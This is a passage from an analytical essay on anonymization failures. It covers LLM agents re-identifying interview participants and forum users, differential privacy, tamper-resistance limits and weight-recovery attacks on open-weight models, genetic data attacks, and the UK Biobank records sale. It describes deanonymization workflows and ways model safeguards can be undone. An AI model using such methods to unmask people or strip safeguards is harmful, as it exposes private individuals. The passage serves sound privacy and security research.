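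Narayanan, who had co-written the Netflix attack, and the computer scientist Edward Felten replied in *No Silver Bullet* (2014). They argued that nobody knew an effective way to anonymize location data, and that one could not calculate the probability of re-identification from demonstrations meant only to prove an attack possible. They said the other side's low estimates depended on assuming that an attacker had artificially little information.

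Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides have different kinds of data in mind. Cavoukian and Castro accepted that data with very many details per person are hard to de-identify, and Narayanan and Felten replied that most interesting datasets now have that much detail. The health department's test is decent evidence that matching is hard for a short table of coarse attributes, but it doesn't show that matching is hard for location traces, film ratings or free text.

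The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. Yakowitz treats the absence of known attacks as evidence of safety, although some attacks go unreported. Narayanan and Felten want evidence of safety before release, partly because nobody can patch a published dataset, a reason that does not depend on any particular re-identification rate.

### Language models and the cost of an attack

On 4 December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, including 125 with scientists. Anthropic had conducted the interviews with its software, Anthropic Interviewer, and had removed some identifying details. The next day, according to *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026), Li sent the company examples of participants' work that a language model had found using web search.

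Li tried to match the 24 scientists' interviews that mentioned published work to specific publications, and linked 6 of them. Some of these publications were theses, which identify the person because they have a single author, while others only narrowed the search to a group of co-authors. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50, so trying all 1,250 interviews would cost less than $625.

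Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". If so, this case does not fit claim 1, because the company was not relying on the redaction to protect privacy. Participants may have understood the agreement differently, since the interviewer had told those in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. Anthropic clarified the dataset's description but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026.

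Other researchers attacked the same transcripts, with these results:

| Study | Interviews tried | Matches | Share of those tried |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li | 24 scientists who mentioned published work | 6 | 25% |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 | 27% |
| Li, Wen and Li | All 1,250 | 53 | 4.2% |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | 43 | 3.4% |

The higher rates come from people who had talked about their research, so they are weak evidence about the average participant. The last two counts differ, although the teams overlap. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification*, included cases where the evidence pointed to a small group, such as a paper's coauthors. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, used several rounds of verification. In all four studies, researchers judged the matches from public evidence, without confirmation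 from the participants.

The risk of re-identification can also grow without a better model. Li rejected one likely match because the paper the scientist described still seemed to be under review. Once that paper is published, anyone can use it to check the match. The published paper would be the kind of new auxiliary information that claim 2 describes.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested the approach on more people. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. They then asked an AI agent, a model that can search the web by itself, to identify the users. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, for $1 to $4 per person. In a larger test, they started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the matching accounts among about 89,000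 Hacker News users. With a threshold strict enough that 99% of the answers were right, they found 45% of the accounts. A version of the Netflix method adapted to this data found 0.1%.

That comparison somewhat overstates the language models' advantage, because the Netflix method was made for ratings and dates and here had to work with a list of 332 job-related attributes. The people were also easier to find than most, since they had linked their forum accounts to LinkedIn and so were not trying hard to stay anonymous. On a harder task, matching the film comments of Reddit users across different forums, the success rate at 90% precision (meaning 90% of the attacker's answers were right) was 3% for users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

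Precision also depends on how many of the targets are in the attacker's list at all. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this, which in words is:

precision = (m × c) / (m × c + m × w + (1 − m) × f)

Suppose an attack names the right person for 50% of the targets who are in the list and the wrong person for 5% of them. Suppose it also names somebody for 2% of the targets who are not in the list. If every target is in the list, 91% of the attack's answers are right. That figure falls to 68% if one target in ten is in the list, and to 20% if one in a hundred is. An attacker can respond by answering only when very confident.

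Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one target in 10,000 were in the list, a strict attacker could still find 9% of the targets who were in it, at 90% precision. Their test was too small to support this estimate. To reach that precision, the attacker could wrongly name somebody for at most about one absent target in a million, and the researchers tried only 5,000 absent targets. Even if the test had produced no errors, the true error rate could still be hundreds of times higher than one in a million.

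New methods can also re-identify people in old datasets. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) took 40 search histories from the logs AOL released in 2006. They chose histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests, and excluded users who had searched for their own names. An AI agent made 10 identifications that the researchers could corroborate from public records. A patient reporter might have found the same people in 2006, so the agent mainly reduced the work involved.

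They also repeated the Netflix attack on groups of 1,000 subscribers. With eight known ratings, the model GPT-5 and the original method both found about 99% of the targets. With only two, GPT-5 found 79%, the original method found 56% to 60%, depending on its settings, and another model, Claude 4.5, found 53%. GPT-5 therefore improved on the original method only when very little information was available, but the agents needed only plain-language instructions, while the original attack took two specialists to design.

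### Clinical notes

Hospitals usually de-identify doctors' notes by deleting names, dates, addresses and other listed identifiers. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, tested what can still be inferred from the remaining text, using 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients of a New York hospital. They trained a small language model to predict six facts: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the area was rich or poor, and the month and year of the note. The model inferred sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time and predicted the borough almost as well from redacted notes as from the originals.

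The simulated attacker then looked up everyone in the patient database who matched these facts and picked one at random. At best, this found the right patient 0.34% of the time, about 37 times as often as guessing the most common values. The attacker could not tell which picks were right and needed a complete list of the hospital's patients. Jiang and colleagues point out that real attackers might know more about a patient, which would raise the rate.

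They also apply the 0.34% to the urban population of the United States and conclude that more than 800,000 people are exposed. This does not follow, because on a list ten times as long, about ten times as many people would fit the same six facts, and a random pick among them would be right about a tenth as often. The estimate would hold only if the attacker had a separate patient list for each hospital.

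### Inflated attack rates

Ochs and Habernal (2026), in *The Conundrum of Trustworthy Research on Attacking Personally Identifiable Information Removal Techniques*, argue that researchers have overestimated how well attacks on redacted text work because the models' training data often included the removed information. In one of their examples, a model trained on unredacted court cases restored up to 18% of the names removed from those cases, while models trained on redacted documents restored none. In another, GPT-3 identified 59% of the celebrities in rewritten Wikipedia biographies, but its training data included Wikipedia.

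They also object to a study in which GPT-4 named the people in 5 of 7 Swiss court rulings, because the model had received news reports that gave the names. This objection is weaker, since nearly every re-identification uses public information. By the same standard, Sweeney's identification of Weld would not count, because it relied on a voter list.

For their own test, Ochs and Habernal chose texts that were unlikely to be in the model's training data. The model restored 19% of the items removed from 41 little-watched travel videos and 5.5% of those from 28 Czech court notices. Many of the restored items were famous places or public figures, or came from a name that the redaction software had missed in one spot. The model never recovered the name of a video's creator. Ochs and Habernal still think that attacks on private text may work, but they say that outside researchers cannot test this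 properly because the test would require private documents. Their own ethics board refused to let them use leaked ones.

This criticism mostly does not apply to the attacks on the Anthropic interviews, because Li had results within a day of publication, too soon for a model to have trained on the transcripts. It applies better to a test that Wen and Li also built, which used 822 artificial interviews based on real people with a public presence online. The best models identified the person behind about 48% of the interviews. Three open-weight models identified 15% to 28% without web search, using what they had learned in training. Models will not have memorized most private individuals in this way, so these rates probably do not apply to such people.

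Two of the five best performers in that test were open-weight models. This limits one defence that Lermen and colleagues suggest, having AI companies watch for re-identification attempts and block them, because a company cannot monitor a model that runs on somebody else's computer.

### Stronger redaction and its price

Ordinary redaction software removes only names, addresses and similar items. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) found in *A False Sense of Privacy* that a commercial Microsoft tool failed to protect 89% of the original information in medical records and chatbot conversations. Li and colleagues compared several anonymization methods on the 53 interviews they had found to be identifiable. They attacked each version with three models and measured how much of the information useful to researchers survived.

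| Method | Interviews re-identified, out of 53 | Useful information kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard redaction software (Presidio) | 26 to 40 | 96% |
| Earlier rewriting method using a language model | 10 to 12 | 66% |
| Their own method, which first searches the web for risky details | 0 to 7 | 72% to 76% |
| Differentially private rewriting, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |
| Differentially private rewriting, loosest setting | 4 to 10 | 59% |

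Their method gives the best compromise in the table, and a hospital or company could run a version of it on its own machines. But it comes with no guarantee. The low counts apply only to the three models that Li and colleagues tried in 2026, and anyone who keeps a copy of the interviews can try again with a later model.

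## Mathematical results: which protections hold against future attacks

Tests such as Li and colleagues' cannot rule out a later attack. According to Nissim, Steinke and colleagues (2018) in *Differential Privacy*, older anonymization methods are weak because the data holder has to guess, before release, which columns could identify somebody and what outside information attackers will have. Either guess can become wrong after the release.

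For years researchers responded by patching the methods. Under one popular rule, k-anonymity, the data holder coarsens the quasi-identifiers until every person shares theirs with at least k − 1 others. But if everyone in Carl's group has depression, anyone who knows he is in the group learns his diagnosis without finding his record. Researchers proposed stricter rules to fix this, and others looked for ways around them. Some theorists instead began to study what any method could achieve, starting with the case where the data holder publishes only totals and no individual records.

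### Rebuilding a table from its totals

Suppose the clinic with four patients also asks them whether they smoke. It keeps the records private and publishes the four totals below. An insurer already knows the patients' names, birth years, sexes and postcodes, so it knows who is in each group.

| Group | Members | Smokers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All patients | Anna, Carl, Eva, Nils | 3 |
| Women | Anna, Eva | 1 |
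| Born in 1961 | Anna, Nils | 1 |
| Postcode 4021 | Anna, Carl | 1 |

No single total shows whether a particular patient smokes. But the last three groups together include Anna three times and everyone else once, and their totals add up to 3. The first group includes everyone once, and its total is also 3. Counting Anna two extra times added nothing, so she doesn't smoke, and the other three do.

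The clinic could publish slightly wrong totals instead. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that small errors in the totals don't protect the data if someone publishes enough of them. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) gives a short version of the proof. Suppose a hospital with 1,000 patients reports the number of smokers in every possible group of patients, and each count is off by at most 50. The attacker looks for any list of 1,000 yes-or-no guesses, one per patient, whose totals are within 50 of every reported count. At least one such list exists, because the true list meets this condition.

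Any list that passes must be right about at least 800 of the 1,000 patients. Suppose a list marked 101 smokers as non-smokers. The hospital answered a question about exactly those 101 people, and its answer must have been at least 51. The list implies an answer of 0, which is more than 50 away, so the attacker would have rejected it. A list that passes can therefore be wrong about at most 100 smokers and, by the same argument, at most 100 non-smokers.

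This attack needs 2^1000 answers, which no hospital could give. Dinur and Nissim's second attack is practical because it needs only about as many answers as there are people, each about a randomly chosen group, and a standard optimization method then finds the list quickly. It works only if the errors are well below the square root of the number of people. For a million people that means well below 1,000, or 0.1%, and many published statistics are more accurate than that.

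The attack does not work on every set of totals. A single table of how many people are in each age group, for example, is safe with much smaller errors. But reconstruction has worked in practice. Researchers broke Diffix, a commercial system designed to resist reconstruction with less noise than the theory calls for, and the Census Bureau's reconstruction started from published tables.

Preventing reconstruction does not guarantee privacy either. If a hospital answered every query using only the records of a random half of its patients, nobody could reconstruct the full set of records, but the answers could expose everyone in that half.

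Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, stress that the reconstruction result applies to every method of protecting data. A data holder can therefore only choose how much accuracy to give up and what protection to get in return.

### Differential privacy

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2006), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, put that choice on a mathematical footing in the same year that AOL and Netflix released their files. Let M be a procedure that takes a dataset and publishes a partly random result. M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person and any set S of possible results,

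Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S]

Here e is about 2.718, and the data holder chooses the number ε (epsilon). With ε = 0.1, no result can be more than about 1.105 times as likely with Carl in the data as without him, or the other way round. With ε = 0, the result could not depend on anyone's data and would be useless.

The simplest case is a count, which changes by at most 1 when one person is added or removed. The data holder adds random noise whose probability shrinks by a factor of e^ε with each unit away from zero. Shifting the true count by 1 then changes the probability of any published number by at most that factor, as the definition requires. At ε = 0.1, the published count is on average about 10 too high or too low.

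The definition also limits what an attacker can conclude. If the attacker gives probability p to Carl being in the data, then after seeing the result that probability is at most

p / (p + (1 − p) × e^(−ε))

For p = 1% and ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.905), or about 1.1%. If the data holder makes ten such releases about the same people, the ε values add up to 1 and the limit rises to about 2.7%.

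| Attacker's belief before | Limit after 1 release | Limit after 10 releases | Limit after 100 releases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 23.2% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 73.1% | Over 99.9% |

These are worst cases. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) derives them for an attacker who knows everybody else's records and everything about Carl except whether he is in the file. Most attackers know far less, but the last column shows that a small ε per release guarantees almost nothing over enough releases.

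Critics have objected that differential privacy limits relative risk, while people care about absolute risk. A rise from 50% to 73% matters far more than a doubling from 0.001% to 0.002%. Kazan and colleagues answer that differential privacy also limits the absolute change, to 2.5 percentage points at ε = 0.1 and about 24 at ε = 1. This answers the objection well for small values of ε, but a 24-point change is still large.

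### New information and repeated releases

The proof doesn't depend on what the attacker knows or how much computing power the attacker has. The limit still holds if the chess club posts its membership list ten years later or somebody builds a much better language model. Dwork and Roth use the Netflix attack as an example. If Netflix's release had been differentially private, IMDb reviews would have helped an attacker learn no more about a subscriber in the data than about somebody who was never in it.

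Differential privacy is therefore an exception to claim 2, that something new eventually defeats the protection. Being unable to recall released data also matters much less, because the limit applies to every copy for as long as it exists. And the data holder can publish the method, including the amount of noise, without weakening the protection.

The second advantage is that privacy losses add up predictably. Nissim and colleagues imagine two professors who use the same student database. In March, one writes that 202 of 3,005 freshmen come from families earning over $350,000. In April, the other gives the figure as 201 of 3,004. Each figure looks harmless, but together they reveal that the one student who left in between comes from a family earning over $350,000. Neither professor could have prevented this alone. If a differentially private system had given them noisy counts, say 204 and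 199, a reader could not have drawn that conclusion, and the university could have calculated the combined risk by adding the two ε values.

Data holders can therefore set a total in advance, often called a privacy budget, and stop answering when they reach it. Simple addition overstates the loss when there are many releases. For 100 releases at ε = 0.1, it gives 10, while a tighter formula that Kazan and colleagues quote gives about 6.3 if the data holder accepts a weaker guarantee with an additional allowance of one in a million. Dwork points out in *Differential privacy* that loose limits make data holders give up usefulness for no reason.

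The addition works only for differentially private releases. If the clinic had also published the four exact totals above, the insurer would know that Anna doesn't smoke, no matter how the clinic protected its other statistics.

### Accuracy and facts about groups

An error of 10 doesn't matter in a count of 20,000 smokers in a city, but it makes the four-patient table worthless. Nissim and colleagues give a rule of thumb that a dataset with 1/ε or fewer records is almost useless. Asking many questions also increases the error in each answer. If a data holder spreads a budget of 0.1 evenly over 100 counts, each count gets ε = 0.001 and an average error of about 1,000. Differential privacy therefore suits a statistical office better than a researcher studying a rare disease. It also rules out handing over the original records at all. Differentially private rewriting did badly in Li and colleagues'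 comparison for a similar reason.

Differential privacy does not protect some things that people would call private, whatever the value of ε. Suppose a study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer that knows Carl smokes raises his premium. Carl is worse off, but the insurer would have learned the same thing if he had stayed out of the study. Dwork and Roth do not count this as a breach of his privacy. Learning facts about groups is the purpose of research, so a definition of privacy that forbade it would forbid useful statistics.

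Data holders also have to decide what counts as one person's data. Some deployments protect everything a user has contributed, while others protect only what the user did on a single day. An organisation could truthfully advertise ε = 0.1 in either case, but if that figure applies per day, the limit for somebody with a year of data is 36.5, which is no protection in practice.

### The cost ceiling for open weights

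Developers can apply differential privacy to a model's training data, which limits what the weights reveal about any one person. In *Five things privacy experts know about AI*, Desfontaines calls it the only robust way to stop a model from memorizing its training data. But the developer has to know whose data is whose, and Desfontaines considers that impossible for text collected from the whole web. Differential privacy is more realistic for fine-tuning on a well-understood dataset.

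Differential privacy does little against misuse, even where it works. A dangerous capability usually rests on general knowledge that appears in documents by many people, and differential privacy is designed to let a model learn such knowledge. A model trained this way could avoid revealing Carl's diagnosis and still explain how to culture a pathogen.

There is a fairly simple argument that no comparably strong guarantee against misuse is possible. Anyone who holds the weights can change any of them. If some setting of the weights gives the model a dangerous ability, nothing in the file can prevent an attacker from reaching that setting. The developer can only make it harder to find, as Casper and colleagues also conclude.

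The difficulty also has a ceiling, because an attacker can ignore the safeguard and train the ability in afresh, on this model or on another one. The cost of the cheapest attack is therefore the smallest of these:

- the cost of undoing the safeguard
- the cost of training the ability in afresh
- the cost of getting the ability from another available model.

Tse and colleagues describe the goal of tamper-resistant fine-tuning as bringing the cost of an attack closer to that of full retraining. But the most a safeguard can make an attack cost is usually well below that, because an attacker who wants one ability does not have to rebuild the rest of the model. Suppose a developer spends $50 million training a model on 10 trillion words, after leaving out 10 billion words of hazardous biology. The missing text is a thousandth of the total, so training the finished model on it once would cost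 about $50,000, and ten times about $500,000. These figures are invented, and they assume that the model learns the material as readily late in training as it would have from the start. Collecting the text might also cost more than the computing. Even so, this limit applies to every method, including pretraining data filtering, which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested as a safeguard in *Deep Ignorance*.

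Unlike ε, the ceiling falls when computing gets cheaper, when somebody finds a more efficient way to train, or when another developer publishes an unprotected model with the same ability. A high cost may still deter most people, but only one attacker has to pay it, because that attacker can share the result.

### Looking for a certificate

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows that measuring how much information about hazardous material the weights contain is not enough to prove a minimum amount of fine-tuning needed to recover the hazardous ability. A developer might expect a model with less of this information to need more fine-tuning, but two models that contain the same information and give the same answers can respond very differently to fine-tuning.

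A model with two weights shows how this can happen. It multiplies its input by a and then by b. The output equals the input both when a = b = 1 and when a = 100 and b = 0.01. Fine-tuning changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, so one small step changes the product a × b in proportion to a² + b². This sum is 2 for the first version and about 10,000 for the second, so the second learns about 5,000 times faster at the same step size. An attacker can convert the slow version into the fast one without changing the model's behavior.

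With only two weights, the attacker could take bigger steps instead. In a large model, rewriting can speed up some changes and slow down others, so changing the step size does not always have the same effect. Any valid certificate would have to cover the fastest attack on every rewritten version. The same paper argues that this problem explains the resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured, because rewriting an unfiltered model with little compute produced similar resistance. The paper does not prove that every kind of certificate is impossible, but measuring the knowledge in a model at release is evidently not enough.

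### Formal definitions and the TaylorMLP attack

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, took up a different kind of protection. Some researchers have proposed publishing weights in a disguised form that users can run but cannot turn back into the original. This would protect the developer's ownership and, its proponents hope, prevent misuse. The proposals came without precise security claims, so Yang and colleagues wrote three definitions, each in the form of a game that an attacker should almost never win:

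1. **Weight recovery.** The attacker receives the disguised file and tries to reconstruct the original weights.
2. **Efficient inference.** The developer has made the disguised model slow on purpose. The attacker tries to get the same outputs with less computing.
3. **Indistinguishability.** The developer trains two models on the same data and publishes one in disguise. The attacker sees both originals and tries to tell which one it was.

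They prove, under some assumptions about cost, that an attacker who can win the first game can also win the other two. Recovering the weights therefore breaks a scheme under all three definitions.

They then tried this on TaylorMLP, a scheme other researchers had published in 2024. It replaces some of a model's weights with the coefficients of a Taylor series, a sum of simple terms that approximates a more complicated function. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, it replaces about 1.4 billion weights. The resulting model runs up to eight times slower, and TaylorMLP's designers said that fine-tuning it was infeasible.

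Each published coefficient is an original weight W multiplied by a known function of a hidden number u. The flaw is that the same W and u appear in several coefficients. Suppose two coefficients are W × 3u² and W × 3u, and their published values are 150 and 30. Dividing the first by the second cancels W and leaves u = 5. Then W is 150 / 75 = 2. The functions in TaylorMLP are less convenient, but a computer can solve the resulting equations numerically in the same way.

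Yang and colleagues ran the attack on six models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. They recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the disguised weights to within 1% of the true values. Attacking the largest model took under ten minutes on a machine without a graphics processor and cost an estimated $0.22.

The failure resembles the New York taxi numbers more than the Netflix ratings, because the attack needed no new technique and a careful reviewer could have found it before publication. Trying to write a proof might also have exposed it.

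### Choosing what to prove

A scheme could pass the weight recovery test and still not prevent misuse. An attacker who cannot recover the original weights may be able to fine-tune the disguised version or train a new model on its outputs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this definition of security is too weak to be useful in practice, except for showing that a scheme is insecure. An attacker cannot win any of their three games by adding a harmful ability or removing a refusal.

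The indistinguishability game seems to have the opposite problem. A disguised model is supposed to give the same outputs as its original, so an attacker who holds both originals could run all three models on the same prompts and see which original matches the disguised one. If so, the definition would reject any scheme that preserves the outputs, even one that hid the weights perfectly.

Stronger cryptographic methods let a user run a model without seeing its weights, and their security proofs are based on well-studied assumptions. But they need orders of magnitude more computation than running the model normally. They also require the developer or another server to take part in each run, so they are a form of controlled access.

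Yang and colleagues want developers to attack their own schemes even when they have a proof, because real software can differ from the mathematical model. Suppose somebody proved that tampering with a model to train in a certain biological ability costs at least $1 million. A user could still paste the missing papers into the prompt, and the developer still wouldn't know whether $1 million is enough to deter the people it is worried about.

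## The institutional record: how data holders moved to controlled access

Many researchers need individual records, which differential privacy does not allow data holders to release. Hospitals, statistical offices and research funders have therefore often left the records largely unchanged and restricted who may use them and where. This is the reaction described in claim 4, a move to controlled access after a protection fails. Genetics has one of the longest histories of this, but the main data holder there later reversed most of the move.

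### Genetic study results, closed in 2008 and mostly reopened in 2018

To find genetic causes of a disease, researchers compare people who have it with people who don't. They look at hundreds of thousands of markers (places in the genome where people commonly differ) and report how often each variant appears in each group. Until 2008 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) posted many of these pooled figures online for anyone to use. A percentage calculated from a thousand patients did not seem to reveal anything about any one of them.

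In *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) developed a forensic method for telling whether a particular person's DNA is in a mixture from many people. They could detect people who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA. The same calculation works on published percentages if an attacker already has the target's genetic profile.

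Suppose a variant makes up 30% of the copies in the general population and 32% in a study of patients with depression, and both of Carl's copies are this variant. Carl's 100% is 70 percentage points from the population's figure and 68 from the study's, so this marker counts 2 points toward his having been in the study. One marker is almost no evidence by itself, but the attacker can add up the points from hundreds of thousands of markers. If Carl was in the patient group, the attacker has learned his diagnosis.

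In *Genomic privacy and limits of individual detection in a pool* (2009), Sriram Sankararaman and colleagues worked out how much a study can safely publish. With m independent markers and n participants, an attacker's test scores for participants and outsiders differ on average by about √(m/n) standard deviations. For 1,000 participants and 1,000 markers, the gap is 1 standard deviation, and an attacker who accepts false alarms for 5% of outsiders would detect only about 26% of participants. With 100,000 markers, the gap is 10 standard deviations, and the attacker could detect nearly every participant with fewer than one false alarm per million outsiders.

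The NIH removed the pooled results from its public pages in late August 2008, around the time the paper came out. Scientists then had to apply for them, as they already did for individual records. The Wellcome Trust in Britain and the Broad Institute in the United States closed similar files. This case fits claim 2 better than most of the five datasets described earlier, because specialists had good reason to think the figures were safe until somebody found a new method. The NIH reacted far faster than Netflix, but it could do nothing about copies people had already downloaded.

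In November 2018, after a public consultation, the NIH returned most of the pooled results to open access. It kept controls on studies that the submitting institution marks as sensitive, for example because the participants come from a small, isolated community or have a stigmatized condition.

Over those ten years, the NIH changed how it weighed the risk of releasing pooled figures against their usefulness. The attack had not become any weaker, and had probably become easier, since millions of people had taken consumer DNA tests and some had posted the results online. There are good reasons for the NIH's conclusion. An attacker needs the target's genetic profile, and anyone who has that can already infer a good deal about the person's health. Doctors use pooled figures to judge whether a rare variant in a patient is likely to be harmful, and they benefit from looking up those figures without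 an application.

Claim 4 therefore needs a qualification, because a data holder may later find that it restricted access too much. The NIH could correct this by publishing the files again, but it would have had no comparable remedy if it had left truly dangerous files open for ten years.

The response to a later attack was narrower. In 2013, Melissa Gymrek and colleagues showed in *Identifying Personal Genomes by Surname Inference* that a man's genome can reveal his surname. Fathers pass their Y chromosome to their sons, usually along with their surname, and genealogy websites let people search for others with similar Y chromosomes. They took genomes that research projects had published without names, found likely surnames on these sites, and combined them with the men's ages and home state. This identified nearly 50 people, counting relatives. They estimated that for white American men,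 the search would return the right surname for 12% and a wrong one for 5%.

The NIH moved the participants' ages to controlled access and left the genomes public. This made the final step of the attack harder without hindering research much, but it works only as long as attackers can't get the ages elsewhere.

### Three forms of controlled access

"Controlled access" covers arrangements that leave the data holder with very different powers.

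The oldest form of controlled access is a download under a data-use agreement. The researcher describes a project, the holder checks the researcher's credentials, their institutions sign a contract, and the holder sends a copy of the data. The contract typically forbids the researcher to share the data or re-identify anyone in it, and requires them to delete the file when the project ends. Once the copy is sent, the holder depends largely on what the researcher reports.

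With a query server, the records stay on the holder's computer. A researcher might ask how many women over 60 with diabetes take a certain drug, and receive only the number. The holder can refuse a question, add noise to the answer or stop answering once a privacy budget runs out. Without such limits, an attacker who asks enough questions can reconstruct records from the answers, as Dinur and Nissim proved. But researchers can't look through the records for errors or try a method the server doesn't support.

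A secure environment gives researchers more freedom. They log in to the holder's computers, see individual records and run their own programs, but cannot download the data. To take out a table or graph, they submit it to a checkpoint, often called an airlock. A checker looks for anything that could expose a person, such as a table cell that describes a single patient, and releases or rejects the file.

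Many data holders plan these controls with a checklist called the Five Safes, which began at the UK's Office for National Statistics in 2003. It covers whether the project is appropriate (safe projects), whether the researchers are trustworthy (safe people), whether the place where they work prevents unauthorized use (safe settings), how much the records could reveal (safe data), and whether the results expose anyone (safe outputs). The table uses the checklist to compare what a holder can still do after granting access.

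| | Download under an agreement | Query server | Secure environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe projects | Compare publications with the approved plan | Refuse questions outside the plan | Inspect the work and stop it |
| Safe people | Ban a researcher and demand deletion | Cancel a login | Cancel a login |
| Safe settings | Audit the institution, if the contract allows it | Keep every record on its own machines | Keep the files on its own machines, but not control who is watching the screen |
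| Safe data | Change future copies only | Remove or coarsen records at any time | Remove or coarsen records at any time |
| Safe outputs | Read results once researchers share them | Limit or blur each answer | Check each file before it leaves |

In most rows, once a researcher has downloaded the data, the data holder's remaining powers work only if the researcher cooperates. In this respect, downloading is closer to publication than to the other two arrangements.

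Some outputs are hard to check even in a secure environment. UK Biobank is a British charity that holds health and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers. In a report published in June, its Oversight Committee warned that somebody could prompt an AI model trained on participants' records to reproduce them (UK Biobank, 2026). *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), by the campaign group medConfidential, argues that researchers should keep such models inside the secure environment, test them there and take out only what they have learned, because nobody can properly check a "multi-gigabyte blob which may include patient data". That seems right for a model trained in the ordinary way, though training with differential privacy could limit how much the model reveals about patients.

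### The burden of proof and the quality of the process

Arvind Narayanan, Joanna Huey and Edward Felten explain the reasoning for restricting access in *A Precautionary Approach to Big Data Privacy*. They argue that unless the method of protection comes with a proof, the future risk of re-identification is "not just unknown, but unknowable", so a data holder cannot estimate it and compare it with the benefits. They conclude that whoever wants to release the data should bear the burden of proof.

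They call this a weak form of precaution. Data holders may still make releases that carry some risk, but they should not publish to everyone by default. A holder could release fewer details, or give the full records only to researchers who sign a contract.

One objection is that keeping data closed also does harm, which can be just as hard to estimate because nobody knows which discoveries a closed dataset would have produced. The risk of releasing data is also not always unknowable. The NIH, for example, could say roughly what an attacker would need and gain, and that was enough for a decision. The argument that the risk is unknowable is much stronger for detailed records, where the holder can't list all the outside information that might match.

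In *Anonymization and Risk* (2016), the legal scholars Ira Rubinstein and Woodrow Hartzog argued that the dispute over whether anonymization works had stalled, and that the law should stop asking whether data are anonymous. They took data security law as their model. Under that law, regulators ask whether a company took reasonable precautions against burglars and hackers. A break-in alone doesn't prove negligence, and a careless company can be at fault before anyone breaks in.

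Rubinstein and Hartzog would judge a data release by the amount and sensitivity of the data, who receives it and for what purpose, how the holder has altered it, what access controls apply, and what the people it describes agreed to. They would also discourage holders from promising anonymity, since nobody can guarantee it.

A regulator can apply this standard on the day of release without knowing what attackers will invent. AOL would fail it easily. Netflix did more to alter its data but would probably fail too, because it gave very detailed records to everyone with no control over their use. The standard's weakness is that an organisation can have a respectable process on paper while lacking one essential control, as happened at UK Biobank.

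### UK Biobank records offered for sale, April 2026

UK Biobank recruited its volunteers between 2006 and 2010 and opened their data to researchers in 2012. It checked the researchers, approved their projects, and removed names, addresses, birth dates and health service numbers before sending out copies of the data under a contract. In 2021 it opened a secure environment, the Research Analysis Platform, and in 2024 it stopped most downloads of participants' records.

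On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that somebody was selling its data on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank. Most of these offered help with analysis or figures that were already public, but three appeared to offer participants' records. Murray (2026, *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*) said on 23 April that at least one dataset seemed to cover all 500,000 volunteers. Alibaba removed the listings with help from the British and Chinese governments.

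Early accounts suggested that approved users had passed on their own copies. In The News' *UK health data of 500,000 people listed for sale in China*, the minister describes the data as legitimately downloaded by three Chinese research institutions. UK Biobank gave a different account in June. The lead researcher on one project said that a postgraduate student who was not registered for it had used a colleague's login. At another hospital, a temporary employee had done the same. UK Biobank has no clear explanation for the third listing, which showed participant numbers from one project although the dataset for sale came from another.

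UK Biobank believes that in all three cases the people involved took the records out of the secure environment. The platform blocked downloads of the original files but let researchers download their own results, and nothing checked whether a results file contained participants' records. Someone could therefore modify the data slightly, save them as results and download them. The committee relied heavily on the institutions' accounts, little of which it could verify.

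UK Biobank had described its controls in terms of the Five Safes, but under "safe outputs" it listed only a review of researchers' publications. The group medConfidential objects in *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again* that the official wording is "screened and approved outputs that are non-disclosive". The difference matters because a student who sells the records never submits a publication for review. UK Biobank knew about the gap and was already buying an automated checking system. The health service had insisted on one before it would supply family doctors' records.

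The controls helped after the breach. UK Biobank gives each project its own participant numbers, so its analysts could trace a dataset to a project from a screenshot of a few rows. It then banned the institutions it held responsible. But its monitoring had missed the listings, and the committee's independent expert noted that UK Biobank might never have known about them without the tip.

There is no evidence that anyone used the listings to re-identify a participant, so this was a failure of access control and provides little evidence about claim 2. UK Biobank says it knows of no re-identification in 14 years without the participant's active help. This is somewhat reassuring, although such attacks can go unreported. The records include diagnoses and, on request, a person's location to within a square kilometre, so the letter introducing the committee's report is wrong to describe the data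 as free of indirectly identifying information. The committee itself recommends new research on the risk of re-identification.

The belief that nobody bought the data is also uncertain, because Xianyu only advertises goods and its sellers deliver files through other services. A contractor working for UK Biobank obtained an extract of participants' data from one seller.

### Copies from before the secure environment

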